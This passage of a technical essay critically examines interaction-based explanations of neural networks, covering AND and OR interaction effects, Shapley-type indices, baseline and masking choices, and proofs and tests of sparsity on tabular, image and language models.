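Sets with fewer than k variables, where k is the maximum order, keep their AND interactions. Any interaction of more than k variables is divided equally among all the k-variable sets inside it. With k = 1, this gives the Shapley value. The index satisfies a weaker version of interaction distribution. *Game-Theoretic Interactions of Different Orders* (2020) states that when a function contains a single AND rule, the subsets of that rule with fewer than k variables get a score of zero. All higher-order effects are therefore assigned to sets of size k, where they can't be distinguished from the effects that belong to those sets.

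Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar start from approximation instead. In *Faith-Shap* (2022), they look for scores E(T), for sets of at most ℓ variables, that come as close as possible to the output on all masked samples:

$$\min_E \sum_{S \subseteq N} \mu(S) \Big( v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; |T| \le \ell} E(T) \Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight μ(S) is infinite for the intact and the fully masked input, so the fit must be exact there. With ten words, a sample with one visible word counts 70 times as much as a sample with five. "Faith-Shap: The Faithful Shapley Interaction Index" proves that only these weights make the fitted scores satisfy linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. Setting ℓ = 1 gives the Shapley values, and setting ℓ = n allows a perfect fit. By the uniqueness result, that perfect fit must consist of the AND interactions. For ℓ between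 1 and n, Faith-Shap does not satisfy the recursive and interaction distribution axioms, which the paper describes as less intuitive.

In an invented example, a network outputs 3 when "take", "it" and "easy" are all visible and 0 on the other seven masked samples. The error in the last column is the squared difference between the network's output and the sum of the scores of all visible sets, averaged over the eight samples.

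| Method | Each word | Each pair | All three | Sum of scores | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND interaction | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | – | – | 3 | 1.88 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 10.5 | 12 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 0 | 1 | – | 3 | 0.38 |
| Faith-Shap, ℓ = 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | – | 3 | 0.19 |

Faith-Shap has half the error of Shapley-Taylor, but it gets this by giving each word a negative score, even though no word has any effect on its own. Only the AND interaction identifies the rule, but the other methods can give an analyst far fewer numbers to read. For ten variables, an index limited to pairs has 55 scores, while the AND interaction has 1,024 effects. If most of those effects were large, an analyst might well prefer the approximation.

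Jie Ren and colleagues also tested the older indices on the networks they had trained to imitate known AND and OR rules. The strongest AND interactions overlapped with the intended ones by 97% and 98%. The overlap was 87% and 90% for the Shapley interaction index, and 35% with k = 2 and 69% with k = 3 for the Shapley-Taylor index. The comparison puts Shapley-Taylor at a disadvantage, because with k = 2 it can never return a rule with three variables. The Shapley interaction index does surprisingly well, so an analyst who wanted only to find the strongest patterns, not to rebuild the output, would lose less by using it.

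### Why the comparison of faithfulness could have only one result

The same paper compares the methods by what it calls unfaithfulness:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{S \subseteq N} \Big[ v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S} w(T) \Big]^2$$

Here w(T) is the score a method gives to the set T, and the average is over all masked samples. The results below are for five-layer networks trained on three tabular datasets on television news, personal income and bicycle hire. Occlusion scores a variable by masking only that variable and measuring the change in the output.

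| Method | TV news | Income | Bicycle hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 125.5 | 55.6 | 11,000 |
| Occlusion | 1,386.2 | 638.7 | 62,000 |
| Shapley interaction index | 6,231.2 | 2,726.1 | 120,000 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 182.0 | 34.7 | 7,685 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 3 | 177.7 | 41.0 | 10,000 |
| AND interaction | 9.4 × 10⁻¹² | 8.5 × 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

Since ρ is the average squared error in the universal matching equation, the theorem implies that the last row must be zero, apart from rounding errors. By the uniqueness result, any method that gives sets different scores from the definition's must have an error above zero.

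In the other rows, the Shapley interaction index has the largest error on all three datasets, as it did in the example with three words, probably because it counts the same interaction several times. Scoring pairs as well as single variables improves on the Shapley value for income and bicycle hire, but not for TV news. The comparison does not include Faith-Shap, the index designed to keep a weighted version of this error small.

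The methods also use very different numbers of scores. To try to reproduce the 1,024 outputs for an input with ten variables, the Shapley value uses ten scores, while the AND interactions use 1,024. A fairer test would compare the methods' errors when both use the same number of scores.

### What matching leaves open

As far as universal matching goes, Li and Zhang are right to object that the effects might be a mere transformation of the output. For example, four arbitrary numbers can serve as the outputs for two variables: 0.7 with both masked, −1.2 with only the first visible, 0.4 with only the second visible and 0.9 with both visible. The formula gives the pair an effect of 0.9 + 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.7 = 2.4, the largest of the four effects. The effects add back up to the outputs exactly, even though no concept is involved.

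Matching guarantees that the full list accounts for everything the network does on the 2^n masked samples. However, this does not predict anything new, since the analyst had to run the network on every one of those samples to compute the effects.

The guarantee also weakens once the analyst keeps only the salient interactions. If Ω is the shortened list, the error on a masked sample can be as large as the sum of the discarded effects that are active there:

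$$\Big| v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; T \in \Omega} I(T) \Big| \;\le\; \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; T \notin \Omega} |I(T)|$$

Qihan Ren and colleagues infer directly from the matching theorem that a few salient interactions summarise the output. This follows only if the discarded effects are small in total as well as individually. For example, if the largest of 1,024 effects is 2.0, the 5% threshold is 0.1. If 50 interactions are salient and each of the other 974 has an effect of 0.09, the discarded effects add up to about 88. Such a case is unlikely, because real effects have mixed signs and most are far below the threshold.

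Sparsity matters because, unlike matching, it can fail. If the outputs were random and independent, an interaction of order k, which adds and subtracts 2^k outputs, would typically be 2^(k/2) times as large as a single output. With ten variables, the interaction among all ten would typically be 32 times as large as an output, and more than half of the 1,024 interactions would pass the 5% threshold. A network with only a few dozen salient interactions therefore has a structure that an arbitrary function would not have.

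Even so, a short list may reflect a network that has learned very little. A network that adds up a score for each word has at most ten effects for ten words, apart from the constant, and none of them joins two words. Li and Zhang found a similar pattern after recolouring photographs so that every bird was blue and every background patch was red. Networks trained on these images classified them with 100% accuracy, but interactions between several image parts made up only a small share of the total strength. The networks could rely on colour without combining the parts of a bird.

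Transferability is meant to separate patterns that belong to the task from patterns that belong to one input. Li and Zhang tested this by training networks on data with little to learn. In one experiment, they gave random labels to a growing share of the training examples in a dataset for locating a device from the strength of its wireless signals. In another, they kept the labels and mixed random noise into the signals. Universal matching held exactly in all of these networks. But as the label or signal noise increased, fewer of the salient interactions on one input were also common on other inputs, and the same interaction less often pushed the output in a consistent direction. Both experiments used one small dataset and one five-layer design, so they show that transferability can expose a failure to learn, but not how reliably it would do so in a large network.

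## What must be chosen before interactions can be measured in a real network?

AND interactions are unique only after the analyst has fixed the output, the input variables and the baseline values. In practice, the analyst must also decide which kinds of interaction to allow and how much error to accept. Each of these five choices can change which concepts a network appears to have. The study that Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026 is a useful example because they made all five choices for three kinds of data.

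| | Images | Text | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 photographs, one for each category of the ImageNet collection | 100 sentences | 100 motorbikes |
| Variables | 10 of 25 blocks of an early feature map | 10 words or phrases, picked by hand | 9 labelled parts |
| Mask | a fixed vector replaces the block's activity | a fixed vector replaces the embeddings | the part's points move to the centre |
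| Output | log-odds of the true category | log-odds of the predicted next token | log-odds of the true category |

### The output

Whether two words interact can depend on whether the network's output is measured in log-odds or as a probability. Suppose the log-odds are 0 with both words masked, 2 with only one visible and 4 with both visible. The words' effects add up, and their interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, which give an interaction of 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.5 = −0.28, so the pair counts as a concept only when the output is measured as a probability.

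The analyst must also choose which answer to explain. For language models, Zhang and colleagues explain the token that the model predicts, while Qin and colleagues explain the correct answer. When the model is wrong, explaining the predicted token accounts for the mistake, while explaining the correct answer shows how much support that answer had. To compare two language models, Zhang and colleagues use a token that both rank first, so the comparison covers only inputs for which the models' top predictions match.

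### The variables

Interactions among ten variables are feasible to compute, but someone has to choose the variables. For photographs, Zhang and colleagues take the ten blocks with the largest average activity. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, divide the feature map more finely, into 49 or 64 patches, and keep the ten that score highest on Integrated Gradients, a method that rates parts of an input by how strongly the output responds to them. For text, Zhang and colleagues choose phrases by hand, while Li, Zhang and colleagues draw ten words at random after excluding words with little meaning of their own. For motorbikes, the public labels distinguish six kinds of part, and Zhang and colleagues split the wheels and the frame further to get nine variables.

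Whatever the analyst doesn't select stays visible in every masked sample, and this changes what the interactions mean. Let A be the selected variables and B the ones that are always visible. Applying universal matching to both sets gives

$$I_A(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq B} I(S \cup L) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq A$$

where the effects on the right are those the analyst would have found with all the variables in play. With 15 blocks left visible, each reported effect is the sum of 2^15 = 32,768 effects.

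Suppose a network responds to a wheel and a road together. If the road is always visible, their joint effect appears as an effect of the wheel alone, with order one instead of two. Some of the low-order interactions reported for images and text may therefore be parts of larger patterns. Positive and negative effects can also cancel in the sum, which would make the list of interactions look shorter. This problem doesn't arise for the motorbikes because the nine parts make up the whole object.

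### The baseline value

The two-variable function f = x₁x₂, evaluated at the input (1, 1), shows how much the baseline matters. If both variables have the same baseline value b, the output is b² with both masked, b with one masked and 1 with neither masked. The formula then gives each variable an effect of b(1 − b) and the pair an effect of (1 − b)².

| Baseline b | Constant v(∅) | Each variable | Pair |
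|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a baseline of 0, the explanation is a single interaction of 1 between the two variables. With a baseline of 0.5, it has three effects of 0.25 and a constant of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.9, the variables seem to act almost independently. Each explanation matches the function exactly.

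Jie Ren and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as on the network, and they call the best choice of baseline an open problem. Their own solution is to learn the baseline values by minimising

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \Big[ v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; T \in \Omega} I(T) \Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_{T \in \Omega} |I(T)|$$

The first term is the squared error of the shortened list Ω, the second is the total strength of its effects, and λ sets the balance between them.

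The last row of the table above shows why the learned baseline values need a limit. If the baseline equals the input, masking changes nothing, so no interactions remain and the explanation, though as short as possible, is useless. The researchers therefore start from each variable's average over the dataset and let the learned value differ from that average by at most 0.01 times the variable's variance. On 20 inputs from the television news data, a five-layer network usually had fewer strong interactions with learned baselines than with average ones. The researchers present this as an improvement in conciseness, but it also means that a small change in the baseline visibly changed the list of concepts.

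There is still a case for choosing the baseline this way. A baseline of 0 gives the short list for x₁x₂, and a baseline of 0.5 does for (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5). In both cases, the shortest useful explanation recovers the single product that defines the function. It is harder to say whether the same is true of a trained network, because nobody knows its structure in advance.

### Inputs unlike the training data

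Masking also produces inputs that may be absent from the training data. Qin and colleagues explain that replacing variables with average or zero values can add information instead of removing it, for instance by putting uniform grey or black dots in an image. Blurring a region removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes. If the network responds to a grey patch as an object, the measured interactions will include that response.

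One way to remove a word's meaning is to replace the word with a special mask token. Qin and colleagues maintain that this doesn't create unnatural input, but the details of their experiments make that doubtful. They use each model's token for unknown words where a suitable one exists, and otherwise a padding token. Padding tokens normally fill unused space in a batch of texts, so one in the middle of a sentence is unusual input. The replacement also varies within the same model family. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, it is the token that marks the end of a text, while for the 8-billion-parameter version, it is a token meant for padding images. Differences between the two models' interactions may therefore come partly from the mask.

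The Shanghai group's main reply is to mask inside the network, overwriting a block of early-layer activity instead of painting a grey square on the photograph. The later layers still receive a pattern of activity that might not arise from any real photograph. Jie Ren and colleagues also point out that matching holds whether or not the input variables depend on one another. This guarantees only that the interactions correctly describe the network's outputs on strange inputs, not that those outputs are informative about how it handles normal ones. A more direct remedy would be to include masked inputs in training, which is the condition that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets for a valid attribution.

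### Two kinds of interaction

OR interactions suit networks that respond to any one of several clues. In Li and Zhang's example, "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make the review negative, so the effect disappears only when the analyst masks both words.

AND interactions need more effects to represent the same behaviour, as with "novice" and "beginner", and the number grows quickly with the size of the set. Suppose a network outputs 1 if at least one of three words is visible and 0 otherwise. The formula gives:

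- 1 − 0 = 1 for each single word
- 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for each pair
- 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = 1 for all three words

One OR rule has become seven AND effects of size 1, with alternating signs. An OR over ten words would become 1,023 AND effects. The same problem occurs in reverse, since an AND over three words becomes seven OR effects of size 1.

Qin and colleagues show that an OR interaction can be expressed as an AND interaction. If one treats the baseline values as the input and the real words as the masks, the formula for ANDs gives the OR effect with its sign reversed. This works because an OR over three words fails only when all three are missing, which is an AND condition on their absence.

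Li and Zhang write their split of each output between the two kinds as

$$v_{\text{AND}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\text{OR}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(T) - \gamma_T$$

Each masked sample T has its own adjustable number γ, and a computer searches for the γ values that minimise

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} |I_{\text{AND}}(S)| + |I_{\text{OR}}(S)|$$

The search resembles LASSO, a statistical method that penalises the sum of a model's absolute coefficients and so tends to set many to exactly zero. In the example with three words, suppose the AND part receives a fraction a of every output. The total strength is then 7a from the seven ANDs plus 1 − a from the single OR. This total falls from 7 to 1 as a falls from 1 to 0, so the search correctly selects the OR rule.

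The AND-OR method goes further than Jie Ren and colleagues allowed when they refused to refit the effects. Each AND effect is still a dividend, but of v_AND, a function that can be chosen freely during the search.

### Tolerance and noise

The fifth choice is how far the explanation may depart from the network. Li and Zhang allow each masked output to be off by as much as 5% of the change from the fully masked input to the intact one. Fangbo Li's team allows 2%. Zhang and colleagues also use 2%, but of the average change over all inputs:

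$$\varepsilon = 0.02 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x \big[\, |v(x) - v(x_\emptyset)| \,\big]$$

If the average change in output is 10, then ε is 0.2. For an input on which the output changes by only 2, ε is 10% of the change, so Zhang and colleagues' explanations allow a larger relative error for inputs on which masking has little effect.

The tolerance is there because small irregularities in the outputs can produce large interactions. Fangbo Li and colleagues say that this affects high-order interactions most. They subtract a small correction from each output and let the search choose the corrections together with the split. The search chooses whichever corrections, within the limit, make the list of interactions shortest, so the corrections are not measurements of noise.

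If each of the 1,024 outputs in an interaction of ten variables moves by the permitted 2% of the overall change, the interaction can shift by up to about 20 times that change. For an interaction of three variables, with eight outputs, the limit is 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 times the change. The search can therefore erase a very strong high-order effect while staying within the tolerance.

The same arithmetic also supports the researchers' procedure, since random errors of 2% would create large high-order effects that mean nothing. An effect that vanishes when every output moves by 2% is a poor candidate for a concept. But the procedure doesn't distinguish accidental effects from real patterns that depend on many variables, so it removes both. The scarcity of high-order interactions in this literature may therefore partly reflect the procedure.

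### More unknowns than outputs

With ten variables, an AND-OR explanation has 2^11 = 2,048 effects but only 1,024 outputs to match. Many different lists of effects therefore match the network exactly, and sometimes even the search can't decide between them. These are two explanations of the "green hand" outputs, leaving out "he", which has no effect:

| Effect | First explanation | Second explanation |
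|---|---|---|
| "green" | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "hand" | 0.1 | 0 |
| "green" AND "hand" | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| "green" OR "hand" | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sum of absolute effects | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Both explanations give 0.2 for "green" alone, 0.1 for "hand" alone and 2.3 for the two together. No explanation can have a smaller sum, because the effects have to add up to the 2.3 by which the output rises, so the two are equally good by the method's standard. They agree about the strong phrase but differ on the weaker effects, and there are infinitely many equally good explanations between them. Single variables add another ambiguity, because an AND of one word is the same as an OR of one word, so the search can divide the word's effect between them in any proportion.

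This also means the method itself produces some of the sparsity. A standard result in linear programming guarantees that at least one of the explanations with the smallest sum has no more non-zero effects than there are outputs to match. With ten variables, at least half of the 2,048 effects can therefore always be zero, even if the outputs are random numbers. Allowing some error in matching the outputs can only reduce the smallest sum.

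Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search encourages sparsity, and they treat it as an open question whether the effects it finds are sparse in practice. Their main evidence is that they count fewer than 80 salient interactions per input on average for each model, far below the 1,024 that the search could guarantee for arbitrary outputs. In further support, Jie Ren and colleagues had earlier found that most effects were close to zero when they used only AND interactions, which leave no split to choose. This convinces me that the search doesn't create all of the sparsity, but it doesn't establish how much the search adds. One could find out by running the same search, with the same tolerance, on a network's outputs after shuffling them among the masked samples.

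Non-uniqueness matters more when researchers compare two lists of interactions. Fangbo Li and colleagues report that the interactions are sensitive to the γ values, which makes comparisons between networks unstable. To compare a network before and after pruning (deleting some of its parameters), they search for both explanations at once and add a penalty for interactions that the two networks don't share. An effect of 1 in each network adds 3 to the total being minimized if the two effects have the same sign and fall on the same set, and 4 otherwise. The search therefore favors explanations that overlap. This makes the comparison more stable, but the search itself produces part of the measured overlap.

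Separate searches carry the opposite risk, because they can find different explanations for almost identical outputs. Qin and colleagues extracted interactions from the same multiple-choice questions under prompt templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and colons. When the model's answer changed, about half of the salient interactions reversed their sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept both their sign and their approximate size. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues attribute this instability to the models' unreliable inference. That may well explain some of it, but the separate searches could also have contributed. Repeating the comparison with AND interactions alone or with a joint search could separate the two causes.

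### The cost of 2^n runs

With ten variables per photograph, the 1,000 photographs in Zhang and colleagues' study require about a million runs of each image network. Even with so few variables, Fangbo Li and colleagues report experiments lasting four to eight hours for image networks and six to eight for language models, on a machine with six high-end graphics processors. They call selecting ten patches a sampling-based approximation. But the reported effects include those of the unselected patches, so the method is better understood as an exact measurement of interactions among the ten selected patches than as an approximation of interactions among all patches.

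An analyst can save time by computing only small interactions. An AND interaction of three variables uses only masked samples with at most three variables visible. For 25 variables, there are 2,626 such samples out of more than 33 million. However, the analyst then learns nothing about larger patterns and runs the network only on almost completely masked inputs, where the objection about unnatural inputs is strongest.

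Another way to save runs is to exploit sparsity. Suppose an analyst knew that a network with 25 variables used a single AND rule. Masking each variable in turn would reveal which ones belong to the rule, because the output would drop only for those. This would take 27 runs, including one on the intact input and one on the fully masked input. Real networks use more than one rule, so practical methods need more carefully chosen sets of masks. Researchers outside the Shanghai group are working on this. For example, Kang and colleagues' *Learning to Understand* (2024) identifies interactions through the Möbius transform, and their *SPEX* (2025) aims to scale up interaction explanations for language models. Results from a method that assumes sparsity aren't evidence of sparsity unless the analyst checks the resulting list of interactions against masked samples that the method didn't use.

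The group avoids this computation by building a different network. In *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023), every internal unit is an AND interaction. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the outputs of a few units in the previous layer, called its children. It outputs this sum if every child is active and the sum is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. In the first layer, the children are the input variables, measured as their distance from the baseline value.

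If the analyst masks one variable, every first-layer unit that depends on it switches off, and so does every later unit built on those. A unit that depends on the set S is therefore active only when all of S is visible, which is exactly the AND trigger. The network's output is a weighted sum of all the units, so

$$I(S) = \sum_{u:\, R_u = S} w_u z_u$$

where R_u is the set of variables on which unit u depends, z_u is the unit's output on the intact input and w_u is its weight. A single run gives every interaction. Dividing each effect equally among its variables then gives exact Shapley values, which were the researchers' main goal.

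Chen and colleagues tested the design on three tabular datasets with 8 to 12 variables and on two collections of small images. They checked its Shapley values against exact calculations, using 12 randomly chosen variables for each image, and found errors of around 10⁻⁷ or less. They also compared the design's accuracy with ShapNet's, an earlier network built for the same purpose. The shallow version of ShapNet also gives exact values but handles interactions between only a few variables, while the deep version handles interactions between more variables but its values are not exact.

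| Dataset | HarsanyiNet | Shallow ShapNet | Deep ShapNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.16% | 40.18% | 93.85% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 89.34% | 20.48% | 73.51% |
| Income | 84.57% | 84.14% | 84.72% |
| Yeast proteins | 59.91% | 57.17% | 59.70% |
| TV news | 82.20% | 79.72% | 82.46% |

On photographs, HarsanyiNet is far more accurate than either of the two networks it is compared with, and on tabular data it is about as accurate as the deep version. Those networks are also special designs, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy one loses by using a special design instead of an ordinary network.

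HarsanyiNet's design also limits the number of interactions in advance. The version for tables has three layers of 100 units, so it can contain at most 300 interactions, while the 12 variables of the income data can form 4,096 sets. Chen and colleagues justify the limit by measuring ordinary networks, where they too found only a few salient interactions. HarsanyiNet's accuracy on the tabular data suggests that a few hundred interactions are enough for those tasks. That accuracy doesn't show what an ordinary network has learned, because a HarsanyiNet has to be trained from scratch and can't be used to explain an existing network.

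## Under what conditions can it be proved that a network uses few interactions?

A HarsanyiNet has few interactions because its designers limit the number of units. The definition places no such limit on an ordinary network, which could have 1,024 salient interactions with ten input variables. Proving that it has far fewer requires assumptions about how the network behaves on masked samples.

Ren, Gao and colleagues made the first attempt at such a proof in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023), and a revised version appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. Zhang and colleagues replaced two of the proof's three assumptions in 2026. Both results start from the network's average output when a given number of variables is visible, and both depend on the cancellation ratio η, the share of the total interaction strength that remains after positive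 and negative effects of the same order are added together.

### Three assumptions about masked samples

Let u(S) = v(S) − v(∅) be the rise in output when the variables in S are visible, and let $\bar u^{(m)}$ be the average of u(S) over all sets of m variables. With ten variables, $\bar u^{(3)}$ averages 120 outputs. The published theorem assumes that:

1. **No interaction has an order above M.** I(S) = 0 whenever |S| > M.
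2. **The average output rises as more variables become visible.** $\bar u^{(m')} \le \bar u^{(m)}$ whenever m′ ≤ m.
3. **The average output doesn't collapse under masking.** For some constant p > 0, $\bar u^{(m')} \ge \left(\frac{m'}{m}\right)^p \bar u^{(m)}$ whenever m′ ≤ m.

Assumption 1 in the first version of the paper was that all derivatives of the output above order M are zero, which is stricter than the theorem needs. For example, the function x₁²x₂ has a nonzero third derivative, but its only interaction (with baselines of 0) is between two variables. The published version therefore assumes only the condition on interactions, and the condition on derivatives is one way to meet it.

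Qihan Ren and colleagues defend assumption 2 by arguing that although unmasking one particular word may well lower the score, the average over many sets of words is much steadier. In the first version they also suggest that the analyst can leave background patches or articles such as "the" out of N if they break the pattern. Choosing the variables this way makes the assumption more likely to hold.

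The constant p bounds how quickly the average output can fall as the analyst masks more of the input. If p is 1, the average output with half the variables visible must be at least 50% of the full rise. This minimum drops to about 35% if p is 1.5 and to about 0.1% if p is 10. Some value of p satisfies assumption 3 whenever all the averages are positive. The theorem sets no upper limit on p, so the assumption restricts the network very little.

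The "green hand" example meets all three assumptions. Its average rises are 0.1 with one word visible, 0.87 with two and 2.3 with all three. M can be 2, and the smallest p that works is about 3.1. If {green, hand} were the only interaction, neither word would have an effect on its own. The average would be 0 with one word visible and positive with two, so no value of p would satisfy assumption 3. The theorem would therefore not cover this network, even though it has only one interaction.

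*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which applies interactions to the fine-tuning of language models, describes the three assumptions as "sufficient conditions" for sparsity. The assumptions are clearly not necessary, and whether they are sufficient depends on two other quantities in the proof.

### From average outputs to a total for each order

The proof first adds up the effects of all interactions of the same order:

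$$A^{(k)} = \sum_{|S|=k} I(S)$$

These totals determine the averages. Let $q_{m,k}$ be the chance that m variables, drawn at random from the n, include a particular set of k variables. This chance is $\binom{m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Averaging the universal matching equation over all sets of m variables therefore gives

$$\bar u^{(m)} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} q_{m,k}\, A^{(k)}$$

In the "green hand" example, the total is 0.3 for single words and 2.0 for pairs. With two of the three words visible, each word is present two thirds of the time and each pair one third of the time. The average is (2/3) × 0.3 + (1/3) × 2.0 = 0.87, as before.

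The other two assumptions confine these averages to a range. By assumption 2, no average is below zero. Setting m′ = 1 in assumption 3 gives an upper limit, so

$$0 \le \sum_{k=1}^{M} q_{m,k}\, A^{(k)} \le m^p\, \bar u^{(1)}$$

The harder step is to go from a limit on these weighted sums to a limit on each total. Qihan Ren and colleagues divide each total by $\bar u^{(1)}$ and write the result in base n, as one writes an ordinary number in base ten. They then merge all the digits from the place $n^{\lfloor p \rfloor}$ upwards into one term, where ⌊p⌋ is p rounded down:

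$$\frac{A^{(k)}}{\bar u^{(1)}} = \lambda^{(k)} n^{p+\delta} + \sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor p \rfloor - 1} a^{(k)}_i n^i, \qquad |\lambda^{(k)}| \le 1$$

For example, suppose a total is 252 times $\bar u^{(1)}$, with n = 10 and p = 1.1. The hundreds and tens combine into 250, which is about 10 to the power of 2.4, and the remaining digit is 2. The exponent 2.4 is p + δ, so δ is about 1.3.

The exponent δ is the same for every order, and the researchers choose it so that $\lambda^{(k)}$ is 1 or −1 for at least one order. They show that the weights $q_{m,k}$ form a matrix of full rank, so the leading terms can't cancel for every m at once. Therefore, for some number of visible variables m₀, a combination λ of the leading terms is nonzero. Substituting m₀ into the inequality above bounds δ in terms of λ and the lower digits. They summarise the result by saying that each total is of order $n^{p+\delta}$.

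The weakness is that λ depends on the unknown totals, and δ can be large when λ is small. An invented function shows how much this matters. With ten variables, let the output depend only on how many are visible, and let it rise in equal steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1, except that it is 0.412 instead of 0.4 with four visible and 0.51 instead of 0.5 with five. The averages rise throughout, the interaction of order ten is exactly 0, and p is only about 1.1. The effects are:

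| Order | Number of sets | Effect of each set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 165 | 0 |
| 4 | 210 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 252 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 210 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 120 | −0.21 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 10 | −0.252 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

At the 5% threshold, 647 of these interactions are salient. The function meets all three assumptions with M = 9, the value Qihan Ren and colleagues use in their tests, and its order-six total is 252 × $\bar u^{(1)}$, as in the example above. A bump of about 1% in two of the averages was enough to raise the number of interactions from ten to hundreds. So a small p doesn't guarantee a short list of interactions. The analyst also needs a small δ, or has to accept an explanation that doesn't reproduce such bumps.

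### From a total to a count

The last step of the proof turns the total for an order into a limit on the number of salient interactions. Let τ be the threshold and $R^{(k)}$ the number of interactions of order k whose absolute effect is at least τ. The cancellation ratio for that order is

$$\eta^{(k)} = \frac{\sum_{|S|=k} I(S)}{\sum_{|S|=k} |I(S)|}$$

If there are 30 salient interactions and the threshold is 0.1, their absolute effects must add up to at least 3. This is the whole argument:

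$$\tau R^{(k)} \le \sum_{|S|=k} |I(S)| = \frac{|A^{(k)}|}{|\eta^{(k)}|}$$

Dividing by τ gives the bound on $R^{(k)}$, and substituting the expression for $A^{(k)}$ gives a count of order $n^{p+\delta}/(\tau|\eta^{(k)}|)$. The inequality holds for any list of numbers, because a fixed total can contain only a limited number of large items. In the "green hand" example, with τ = 0.1, it allows up to three salient single words and up to 20 salient pairs, although the input has only three pairs, one of which is salient.

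The ratio η is needed because averages alone don't determine how many interactions there are. A network with ten input variables has 1,024 outputs, one for each way of masking them, but only eleven average outputs, one for each number of unmasked variables. Suppose a network simply adds up scores for ten words. Giving 22 of the 45 word pairs an effect of +1 and another 22 an effect of −1 creates 44 more interactions, but all eleven averages stay the same because the pair effects sum to 0. The assumptions about the averages therefore still hold, and only η changes, falling to 0 for order two.

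In the published abstract, Qihan Ren and colleagues list only the three assumptions as conditions for a network to encode relatively few interactions. In the body of the paper, they treat strong cancellation as a separate case and argue that the network still encodes far fewer interactions than are possible unless η is exponentially small. No assumption in the paper prevents η from being that small.

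### The tests on language models

Qihan Ren and colleagues checked the assumptions on three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They used 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They cut each passage off just before a meaningful word, which the model had to predict, and masked ten meaningful words in the remaining text.

The table gives average numbers of salient AND interactions, with a threshold of 5% of the largest effect.

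| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that satisfy assumption 2 | 89.87% | 84.52% | 87.46% |
| Salient interactions in those sentences | 29.06 | 50.71 | 30.16 |
| Salient interactions in the other sentences | 42.67 | 79.71 | 65.94 |
| Salient interactions up to order nine | 28.73 | 50.53 | 30.13 |
| Bound from the theorem | 197.84 | 293.20 | 184.23 |

The values of p were around 0.9 to 1.5. Sentences that break assumption 2 have more interactions, as expected if the assumption is related to sparsity. But their interactions are still sparse, so the theorem can't fully explain why language models have few interactions.

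The researchers had already discarded some difficult cases, namely sentences for which the model predicted a word such as "the" and sentences for which unmasking all ten words raised the log-odds by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. When masking has little effect, the averages can easily go down as well as up. The percentages in the first row therefore describe inputs on which the model was fairly confident and the ten words mattered.

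Assumption 1 hardly restricts anything in these tests, because the researchers set M = 9, which with ten variables excludes only the interaction among all ten words. The first version of the paper described M as much smaller than n. The researchers do show that high-order interactions are usually weak in these models, but only after removing supposed noise of up to 4% of the overall change from each output. The same correction would remove the 1% bump in the invented function and leave its ten single-variable effects.

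Comparing the counts with the bound is a weak test of the theorem, because the true count can't exceed the bound for any function. Dividing $|A^{(k)}|$ by $|\eta^{(k)}|$ gives the sum of the absolute effects, so the bound is the total strength of the interactions divided by the threshold. Its size does indicate how concentrated the effects are. With a threshold of 5% of the largest effect, a mean bound of 184 to 293 corresponds to a total strength of about 9 to 15 times that effect, whereas 1,023 equally strong interactions would give 1,023 times. The bound varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation for LLaMA-7B of 287, almost as large as its mean.

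Qihan Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on the television news data with a five-layer network and a threshold of 10%. They counted an average of 54 interactions, compared with a bound of 229.

### The version of 2026

The 2024 theorem covers only AND interactions. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) argues that the proof extends to OR interactions, since these are ANDs with the masked and visible states exchanged. The assumptions then have to change in the same way. Assumption 3, for instance, would require that masking a single variable causes a reasonable share of the drop in output. A network that still works with any one word masked may not meet this requirement, so the measured values of p don't show whether the changed assumption holds for OR interactions.

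Zhang and colleagues deal with both kinds together. They keep the assumption that the average output rises and drop the other two. In their place they limit how sharply the average can bend:

$$\left|\bar v^{(i+2)} - 2\bar v^{(i+1)} + \bar v^{(i)}\right| \le \frac{C}{n}$$

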